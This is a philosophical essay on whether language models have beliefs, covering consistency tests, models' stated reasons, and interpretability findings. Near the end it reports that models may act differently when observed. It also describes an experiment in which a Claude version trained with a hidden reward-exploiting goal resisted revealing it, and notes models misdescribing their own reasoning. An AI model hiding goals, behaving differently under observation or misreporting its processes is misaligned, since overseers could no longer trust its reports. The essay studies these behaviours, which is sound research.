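Under interpretationism, behaving too erratically can also count against a system's having beliefs, even if it has an elaborate inner life. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask separately whether language models have inner representations and whether they are disposed to act as believers do. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the evidence for representations is strong on this account, but the models' answers may vary too much with the wording of a question for the models to have stable beliefs.

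### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether answers to differently worded questions hang together. One of their cases is a seventy-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. They gave a model his profile with sixteen different prompts about whether he has chronic kidney disease. One prompt asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision:

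- One asked whether to screen him, with no further instructions.
- Four asked whether to screen him under a rule to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four offered a bet that wins *r* points if he has the disease and loses one point if he does not, with *r* set at 19, 9, 4 or 2.
- Four asked whether to screen him if missing a case is *r* times as costly as screening a healthy person.

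The rules, bets and costs match one another. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet wins an average of *rp* points and loses an average of 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20% when *r* = 4. A model that had a definite degree of belief, followed its instructions and chose only by the average result would therefore make the same choice under the 4-point bet as under the 20% rule.

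Smolin and Wilder used 500 patients, 500 moments from games of Werewolf and 500 comparisons from social-science experiments. In Werewolf, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the model had to judge whether a particular player was one. For the experiments, it had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

They then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all of a model's answers about one case. They treated *z* as its degree of belief. The probability that the model reports should scatter around *z*, and for each yes-or-no question:

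log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the question but not on the patient, and *b* must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, the exercise would show nothing, because one number with enough decimal places could encode any set of answers.

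Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* from some cases, then tested predictions on new ones. They inferred *z* from a model's three probability judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For the most capable of the nine models they tested, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with a model's general ability. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions.

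In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left out one way of putting the question when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it to the rules and the bets, then use it to predict the decisions about costs. They also fitted it to two subjects and tested it on the third, and sometimes changed the framing and the subject together. The strongest models' decisions remained highly predictable, with the formula accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy. The observer still inferred *z* from the model's other answers about each new case, so these tests examined only whether a given degree of belief led to decisions in the same way.

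Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to credit the weaker models with degrees of belief, since their answers rise and fall together, but doubt that they hold these beliefs as exact probabilities. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency. For the best of them, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

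It is less clear what has the belief. When two of the models reasoned in writing before giving a probability, each reached different conclusions on different runs. About half the variation in their answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they were continuing. So the degree of belief belongs partly to the trained model, which every conversation shares, and partly to the particular conversation.

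The tests cover only some of what beliefs do. A hospital chart can add up points for age and blood pressure and convert the total into a probability, and a rule can compare that probability with a threshold. Together they would pass the kidney test perfectly, but nobody would say that they believed anything about the patient. They lack most of what goes with a doctor's belief, such as the ability to revise it on hearing an odd detail or to draw conclusions from it about the patient's diet. A language model can do far more than a chart, but these tests measure mainly how its estimates lead to decisions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

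### The reasons that models give

People also expect a believer to be able to say, more or less, why they chose as they did. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the choices that large language models (LLMs) make with the reasons they give. In one set of problems, a model had to choose between two imaginary drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. It also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect, so neither was obviously the right choice. Other sets used the same structure for public policies or software.

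Freedman and Toni used each model's answers to 400 problems of one kind to fit a formula:

log-odds of choosing A = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of steps by which A beats B on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each *b* is the weight the model seems to give that attribute, based on its past choices.

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and *b*₀ is zero. Drug A is one step better than drug B on efficacy, one step worse on safety, two steps worse on durability and equal on adherence. The contributions are +1.5, −1.2 and −1.0, which add up to −0.7, so the formula gives a probability of about 67% that the model will choose B. Safety contributes most towards B, so by this measure it is the reason for the choice. If the model chooses B but gives durability as its reason, the formula has predicted the choice but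 not the stated reason.

On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, but the attribute it picked out matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute matched the one the formula picked out 61.3% of the time.

The gap between 80% and 61% is less striking given the different rates expected by chance. A coin toss would predict half of the choices, but naming one of four attributes at random would match the formula only about a quarter of the time. Many of the mismatches were also close calls, like the invented example. The model's stated reason disagreed with the formula 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest together, but only 11% of the time where they were furthest apart.

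Close calls do not fully explain these mismatches. Freedman and Toni looked at 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the formula picked out another. Deleting the information about the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the information about the attribute the model had named changed it in only 36%. So in these cases the model's other choices were a better guide to what influenced its choice than its own explanation. This fits Ryle's view that we discover people's motives from what they do on other occasions.

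A mistaken reason for a choice doesn't show that there is no belief or desire behind it, since the people with insomnia who took placebo pills were also wrong about why they slept badly. But the mistake does mean that part of the usual pattern is missing. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak kind of superficial belief, confined to small decisions like these. Even "belief" may be the wrong word for what the formula recovers, because the weights measure how much a drug's safety affects the model's choice, which is closer to a preference.

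### Whether these patterns amount to belief

An interpretationist can take Smolin and Wilder's results almost at face value. In three quite different settings, we can predict what a strong model will do by supposing that it has a degree of belief and acts on it fairly rationally. Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires only that such predictions succeed "sufficiently well". It gives no figure, so someone with a high enough standard could still decline to attribute beliefs to the model.

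Schwitzgebel holds that belief requires a broader pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that a patient probably has kidney disease is also disposed to be surprised by a normal test result and to draw further conclusions without being asked. The experiments did not test for these dispositions, and they could not settle whether the models have any conscious experience. They give some support to his idea of belief\*, a state that has everything belief involves except conscious experience.

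Armstrong and Lewis would ask what causes the answers. When sixteen answers go up and down together, they most likely have a common cause, as a person's words and actions do. But *z* is a quantity in the observer's formula, and nobody has found it inside the model. The model also produced each answer separately, after being told to reason first, so it may have worked out a similar estimate sixteen times. That would matter to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who distinguish stored beliefs from conclusions that people work out when asked.

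### "It only predicts the next word"

Some sceptics would call this testing pointless because they think the way language models work already rules out belief. They say a model only multiplies tables of numbers, or only predicts the next word. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines such debunking arguments. An argument of this type works only if the sceptic's explanation of the model's behaviour is incompatible with the explanation in terms of belief, and is the better of the two.

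It is hard to show that explaining a model's behaviour by its mechanism competes with explaining it by belief. Physiologists could in principle explain Mellor's walk to the pub by describing his neurons, and few people would conclude that he did not believe the pub was open. A sceptic about models' beliefs must either debunk human beliefs in the same way or explain why the two cases differ. The exclusion argument that Prior, Pargetter and Jackson used against fragility would imply that the two explanations compete, but it would threaten people's beliefs just as much.

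"Predicting the next word" also describes many different tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to do some logic, or at least something that gives the same result. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that engineers trained a model to predict words, that predicting words is all it does. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but people do things other than reproduce, such as play chess.

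Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the sceptic's explanation, that the model predicted the next word, is better. It is simpler, but it would fit any output, so we can't use it to predict what a model will do next. Suppose a model correctly says where a character in a story will look for a marble that somebody has moved behind her back. If we instead explain this by saying that the model can keep track of what other people know, we should expect it to succeed with other stories about mistaken beliefs.

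Other sceptics appeal to a model's history. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that models cannot have communicative intentions or a picture of their reader's mind, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what readers think by predicting what people write and adjusting to their ratings of its answers. They add that nobody yet knows what kind of history is required for understanding.

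They do allow that debunking may work for reports of conscious experience. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would describe pain whether or not it felt any. The point also has some force for belief, because people with beliefs wrote nearly everything in a model's training text. We should therefore expect the model to sound like a believer on familiar subjects, even if it has no general ability behind the words. Its training does not show that it lacks beliefs, but it does make fluent conversation weaker evidence of belief than the same conversation would be from a human stranger writing to us, so unfamiliar questions are a better test.

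Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may credit models with beliefs if they meet the conditions of some undemanding account of belief, while being more cautious about consciousness. Their example, Fodor's representationalism, requires no experience or self-awareness, but it does require an inner representation. Nobody can establish that a model has one just by talking to it.

### Inputs unlike those tested

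Armstrong asked what entitles us to say that a rubber band would have stretched at noon yesterday, when nobody pulled it. A language model's weights don't degrade as rubber does, so there is less reason to worry that the model has changed since it was last tested. It is harder to know how the model will respond to a new kind of input. Similarly, a rubber band that has stretched an inch under each of a hundred gentle pulls may snap under a strong one, and repeating the gentle pulls would not reveal this.

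The superficialist answers by running more demanding tests. Smolin and Wilder did something like this when they fitted their formula to two subjects and tested it on a third. Success on the third gives ordinary inductive grounds for expecting success on a fourth, and more varied tests give better grounds. On this view, if the pattern would hold up under every further test, then, leaving aside questions about experience, there is nothing more to find out about whether the model has the belief.

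Two mechanisms can produce the same output on every test so far and differ on a later one. Suppose one program makes a verb agree with its subject and another makes it agree with the nearest noun. Both write "the keys are", and their outputs would still match after a million sentences of that kind. But given "the keys to the cabinet", the first continues with "are" and the second with "is". Linguists have tested language models on many such sentences, and Millière and Buckner report that modern models are sensitive to the grammatical structure and do not merely follow the nearest noun.

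Wider testing worked in this case because the linguists already knew which rival rule to look for, but often nobody does. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". Models reliably answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother, which could have come from reasoning or memory. In 2024, people found that models would give the same answer even when the riddle said the mother had died in the crash. Someone who had tried only the usual version, however many times, would have had no reason to expect this.

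People make such mistakes too, as a superficialist can fairly point out. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. But we have long experience of which human abilities go together. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly compare the weights of a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Millière and Buckner describe models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed on variations of that question. Success on hard problems is therefore weaker evidence that such a model can solve easy ones than it would be for a person.

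Grzankowski and colleagues compare the sceptic who cites such failures to a tutor whose pupil does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the pupil had memorised the answers. Even so, the tutor could go on predicting the pupil's marks on the familiar tests, because a pattern can be reliable within limits, though it is hard to know where those limits are.

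A failure can also mislead us about what a model can do. Language models used to be notoriously bad at counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model receives a word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like failing to see the letters clearly than being unable to count them. Someone who knows this will expect the model to have trouble with other questions about spelling, but will not conclude that it cannot count objects.

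## What interpretability shows about the inner causes of a model's answers

Engineers know that a language model receives "strawberry" in chunks because they designed it that way, but they did not design most of what the model does with the chunks. Training adjusts the weights until the answers improve, and running the training does not by itself show engineers what the model's internal states represent or do. Interpretability research tries to find out.

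On Armstrong and Lewis's view, interpretability research is a search for the occupants of causal roles, like the search that led biologists from genes to DNA. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that models are in one way much easier to study than brains, because researchers can measure a model's internal operations precisely, repeat them and change them.

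### Why a correlate is not enough

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information these carry, researchers often use a probe, a small separate program trained to detect from the activations alone whether the text has some feature. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues used probes in 2023 to study Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so discs keep changing colour and the list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board. Othello-GPT still reliably produced legal moves, even after an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. The best probes identified what was on each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

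The activations contain information about the board, but the model might not use it. That information could be like Lewis's "power on" light, which does nothing to make the motor run. We can check this for a light by unscrewing the bulb, and Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the model. They altered the activations so that a black disc would register as white, and the model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The state that the probe had found was therefore one of the causes of the moves.

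A more famous intervention, from 2024, involved Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's language models. Such models seem to represent more things than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns, so researchers can't expect to find one neuron for each thing. Templeton and colleagues trained a second network to describe the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" drawn from a set of millions. One feature was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it, in various languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". The feature reached its highest values only for this bridge, so it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general.

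Researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model usually said it had no physical form when asked, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and towers. The feature would never reach that strength in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that it can make the model talk about the bridge, but is weaker evidence that it does so at its usual strength. The change to Othello-GPT is better evidence because it put that model roughly into a state that a different game would have produced.

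### Adding by turning round a circle

The best-known case in which researchers worked out a whole method, and not just one state, is a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 from the ordinary sum if it is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a program could store all the answers and look them up, like a miniature version of Block's machine. They trained the network on 30% of the questions, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest, and it eventually got nearly all of those right. Someone who had asked it every question would still not know whether it was calculating the answers or had somehow come to store them.

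Nanda and colleagues looked inside and concluded that the network treats numbers as angles. Divide a circle into 113 equal steps of about 3.186° each. Then:

1. The number 100 is a turn of 100 steps, or 318.58°, and 50 is a turn of 159.29°.
2. Together they make 477.88°, which is one full turn and 117.88° more.
3. A turn of 37 steps is also 117.88°, so the answer is 37.

Nothing has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

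The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on the circle. These are 0.75 and −0.66 for 100, and −0.94 and 0.35 for 50. The school formulas for adding angles *a* and *b* then give:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = (0.75)(−0.94) − (−0.66)(0.35) ≈ −0.47

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−0.66)(−0.94) + (0.75)(0.35) ≈ 0.88

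This is the position of 37. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

On this circle 38 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could produce the wrong answer. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, on which an increase of one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps instead of one. On the 14-step circle, 100 lands on position 44, 50 on position 22 and 37 on position 66, so the addition still works. If we add the scores from all five circles with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 38 gets about −2.

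Some of the evidence for this account comes from interventions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the activations that belong to the five circles, the network did worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers. When they removed everything else from its final scores, its error fell by 70%. Interventions also show that the network and a table with the same dispositions to answer have different dispositions to go wrong when damaged. Deleting one entry from the table spoils one answer, whereas removing one of the circles from the network affects the scores for questions of every kind.

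For about the first 1,400 passes through the training questions, the network memorised answers. It then developed the circle method gradually until about pass 9,400, while its performance on both old and new questions hardly changed. After that, as training removed the memorised answers, it suddenly began to succeed on new questions, a late jump that researchers call "grokking". Tests at pass 2,000 and pass 9,000 would have suggested that nothing was happening, but anyone able to measure the circles would have expected an improvement. This is a clear example of a mechanism serving as evidence of what a system will do. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already studied the finished network, and they could not have said in advance when the jump would come.

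### What later studies changed

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues argued that networks with different designs add in different ways. They called the method just described the "Clock" and a second one the "Pizza". A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of combining their turns. The midpoint between 100 and 50 lies in the direction of 238.94°, and doubling that gives 477.88° again. The two methods looked like a case of multiple realisation within one very simple task.

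The difference now seems much smaller. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that networks of both designs arrange their activations in equivalent ways, and that the Clock as first described does not occur naturally. They used a modulus of 59 instead of 113, and included networks trained by Zhong and colleagues. The numbers lie on circles and the final scores depend on the angle of the sum, but the step in between seems to begin by adding the two positions instead of multiplying cosines and sines.

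*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that covers all these networks. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. So whether two networks use the same method depends on how finely we describe the method, just as whether people and octopuses share the state of hunger, which Putnam asked, depends on how finely we describe that state.

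*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that even a network that receives its numbers as images and generates images learns to add with similar repeating waves.

Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that multiplied modulo a prime appeared to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can therefore add the exponents to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. If we order the numbers by exponent instead of size, only a few frequencies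 remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

When researchers used the simplest kind of probe to look inside Othello-GPT for black and white discs, it did badly, but it was almost perfect when they looked for "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. So when a search for an inner state fails, the state may be missing, or the researchers may have described it in the wrong terms.

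### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Unlike the little network, a commercial language model will answer when asked how it adds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such an answer with what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two paths working in parallel, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. For example, if the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The model was not recalling a memorised sum or using the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

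When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without such help.

The model's explanation is a good justification for the answer 95, but it is wrong about how the model reached it. Similarly, a woman who has known for years that seven eights are fifty-six might justify that answer by adding up eights. Freedman and Toni had found a similar mismatch between models' choices and their stated reasons, but they could compare the reasons only with a formula fitted to the choices. Here researchers could compare the explanation with the process that produced the answer.

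The result is also a small real example of Stich's "two sets of books", one for talking and one for everything else. What the model says about carrying seems to have no connection with how it adds, so we might hesitate to say that it believes it carried the 1. But we have no reason to hesitate to say that it believes the answer is 95, since that answer is in both sets of books.

The researchers in this study also asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The model activated features for Dallas being in Texas and then for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised the answer would have had no intermediate step to change. Still, the swap tests only one of the many effects we would expect from a belief that Dallas is in Texas.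 The belief should also affect what the model says about the city's governor, its laws and the drive to Houston.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the patterns it finds may be artifacts of the tools. At the time, people needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. So failing to find any carrying is, on its own, only weak evidence that the model doesn't carry, and finding two other paths that would produce the right answer is much better evidence.

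### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a matter of grasping how things are connected, and use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of it:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate feature does for names, descriptions and pictures of the bridge.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and in some cases keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
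- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them all. Their main example is the network that adds modulo 113.

They argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for understanding why something is so. Its method brings thousands of facts under one principle, relies on truths about angles, and gives correct answers to new questions.

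A slide rule meets these conditions too. It multiplies by adding lengths that represent logarithms, much as the networks in *The Discrete-Log Clock* multiply by adding exponents, and it works for numbers nobody has tried on it. But nobody thinks a slide rule understands logarithms. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that people put the principle into the slide rule, whereas the network learned it from examples. That learning is impressive, but it doesn't change what the network can do now. By Ryle's standard, it can do very little. It can only produce a number from 0 to 112, whereas someone who understands this kind of arithmetic can also spot a mistake in another person's working and switch to a clock with twelve hours.

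Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling the network's understanding "crystallized", because the network cannot adapt to a new kind of problem once training ends. It would be simpler to say that the network contains a principle that something with wider abilities could use to understand arithmetic. Finding a general method inside a large language model would then be stronger evidence of understanding than finding it in the small network, because the large model can also discuss, check and apply sums.

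### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would count as finding a belief. They look for an internal marker of truth, something that distinguishes the sentences a model takes to be true and helps to determine what it writes. They propose four criteria, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the marker is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
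- *Coherence*: a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its mark.
- *Uniformity*: the same marker works for cities, numbers, people and other subjects.
- *Use*: what the model writes depends on the marker in the way that actions depend on beliefs.

Accuracy by itself is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, in some cases with over 80% accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained the word "not". When they added some that did, accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had detected a property that only correlated with truth in the original list. Adding statements with "not" doesn't rule out every other property that correlates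 with truth, such as being something that most Westerners believe. What most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so the second criterion, coherence, doesn't exclude that property either.

Testing the use criterion requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark altered a model's activations for a true statement to resemble those for a false one, then checked whether the model called the statement false. This tests only what the model says when asked about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better experiment, in which a model must choose whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its internal truth marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then chooses the newspaper, the marker guides its choice as a belief would. This experiment could change the belief without changing the desire to stay dry, whereas ordinary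 behaviour shows only their combined effect.

Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because researchers could make little use of a marker that worked differently for every subject. What counts as uniform also depends on researchers' tools. If uniformity were a condition for having beliefs, a model could acquire beliefs because someone invented a better probe, which is as odd as Lewis's suggestion that a man's pain depends on what goes on in other people's brains. But Herrmann and Levinstein mainly want to say when it is useful to speak of a model's beliefs, and uniformity is reasonable for that purpose. Armstrong and Lewis could drop it and require only that each belief have some occupant, wherever it is.

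The evidence so far is mixed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review studies in which a truth marker carried over to new subjects in sufficiently large models. A later study they describe, by Bürger and colleagues, found two markers, one that works for statements in general and one that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

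### From concepts to beliefs and goals

We can find a feature that plainly stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and still not know whether the model believes anything about the bridge. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this gap matters for safety. The concepts *kill* and *humans* would be active in a model whether it represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude, because it could believe that a war has broken out, want one to break out, or suppose for the sake of argument that one has.

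Chalmers calls his project "propositional interpretability": explaining what AI systems do in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most relevant attitudes. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he uses "attitudes" in a broad sense. Even a thermostat plausibly has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70, so a successful log would not show that a system had a mind.

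Chalmers distinguishes a system's current judgments, which its activations encode, from its standing beliefs, which its weights encode. A record of the activations would therefore leave out most of its beliefs. Anyone listing the beliefs encoded in the weights would have to decide how many obvious consequences of a belief to count as further beliefs, a question Schwitzgebel raises with an example about the planets. Chalmers keeps the list short by asking only for the most relevant attitudes, but which ones are relevant depends partly on what the reader wants to know.

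He connects the project with Lewis's question of how to work out what Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts about him. Researchers who study a language model are in nearly the position Lewis imagined. They can look up any physical fact about the model and still not know what it believes. They also need a theory of which physical facts would make it true that the model has a belief, and philosophers disagree about that as much for models as for Karl.

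There is less evidence about goals than about beliefs, but Anthropic describes one suggestive case. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", the line ended with "green" and made sense, but no longer rhymed.

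This looks rather like an intention. According to Friedman and Duede, the philosopher Williams hesitates to call it one because rhymes the model does not choose still influence the line, whereas someone who forms an intention has settled the matter. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that leaves a second open. A cook may intend to make a soufflé and still buy enough eggs for an omelette.

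### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede think the search for beliefs inside models has started in the wrong place. They point out that people can *accept* something, or treat it as true for practical purposes, without believing it. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent and privately think otherwise. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. If a probe found a marker of truth, we could not tell whether it marked belief or acceptance, because both would influence what the model writes and be fairly coherent.

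They support their case with examples from a 2017 neuroscience article by Krakauer and colleagues. One concerns fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they observed the fish hunting, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, and that signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

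Lewis would have agreed with much of this, since he specified what pain does before anyone looked for the brain state that does it. Interventions also depend on behaviour, because researchers judge their effects by what the model then writes. Behaviour now offers more evidence than it used to. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein argued for looking inside models partly because models did so little apart from producing text. By 2026 Friedman and Duede were recommending that researchers study how models use search engines, write code and send e-mails.

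But it doesn't follow that researchers should rely mainly on behavioural tests. In the case of modular addition, they had a complete record of the model's behaviour, and the most interesting question was still open. Interpretability can also help distinguish what a model accepts from what it believes. Researchers could raise the stakes of a question and check whether the internal marker of truth changed along with the answer. If only the answer changed, that would suggest the model's belief had stayed the same while what it accepted had changed.

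Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on behaviour, because the model could pass every test it recognised as one. Anthropic reports an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to have the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automatic judges that reward models during training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features connected with it inside the model. They had an advantage they would not have in practice, because someone had put the goal there on purpose.

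### Matching a network to an algorithm

To show that a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's steps with states of the network, then check that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, because researchers could then match almost any network to almost any algorithm. A complicated enough mapping can carry out the algorithm by itself, just as a codebook that turned a telephone directory into *Hamlet* would have to contain the play.

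Functionalists had met this problem before. Lewis could add more platitudes about pain to exclude the nerve impulse and the heartbeat that fitted Block's toy theory. But in 1988 Putnam, who had by then given up functionalism, argued that even a rock goes through the states of any finite automaton we choose, if we group the rock's physical states in the right way. Adding platitudes does not exclude the rock, because someone who is free to group states in any way can match the longer list too, so we need some limit on what counts as a state.

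Interpretability researchers usually limit the mapping by requiring it to be simple. Nanda and colleagues worked with the network's scores for all 113 possible answers to all 12,769 questions, 1,442,897 numbers in all. A sum of five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in them. A mapping that simple could not have done the additions itself. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar point about Othello-GPT, where researchers could eventually recover the whole board with the simplest kind of probe. Researchers can also fix the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, as Smolin and Wilder did when they looked for one number behind a model's answers.

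The multiplication case shows a drawback of these limits, because the network's method looked simple only under a description that few people would have tried first. Researchers who accept only simple mappings will therefore miss some real mechanisms. Accepting every mapping seems worse for anyone who wants to know what causes a model's answers, because they will find mechanisms that aren't there and no experiment could correct the mistake.

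### Several mechanisms for one ability

Lewis's way of defining mental states works best if one state occupies each role, but models often produce the same kind of answer in more than one way. While the small network was learning to add, it contained both memorised answers and the circle method for thousands of passes through the data. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths for a single sum. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few empty squares remain. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that cruder mechanisms survive alongside more sophisticated ones, and that we should ask which one produced a given answer rather than whether models in general understand.

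A functionalist can easily accept the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they always work together and so can be treated as a single occupant of the causal role. Othello-GPT is a harder case, because if one mechanism chooses its moves in the middle of a game and another takes over at the end, no single state is its knowledge of the game. Lewis might say that "its knowledge of the game" refers to whichever state chooses the moves most of the time, or that its reference is indeterminate. Ryle would not have to choose between these answers, because "it knows how to play" can support the same predictions whichever mechanism is at work.

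The mixture also limits what one successful intervention can show. Changing a disc in the model's board representation in the middle of a game shows that the representation affects that move, but it may not affect a move near the end. Researchers who trace a model's mechanism on a few prompts must therefore judge how far those cases resemble the ones they haven't examined, just as researchers who only test its answers must. Those who trace the mechanism have one more kind of evidence, because they can check whether the same features are active in a new case before they see the model's answer.
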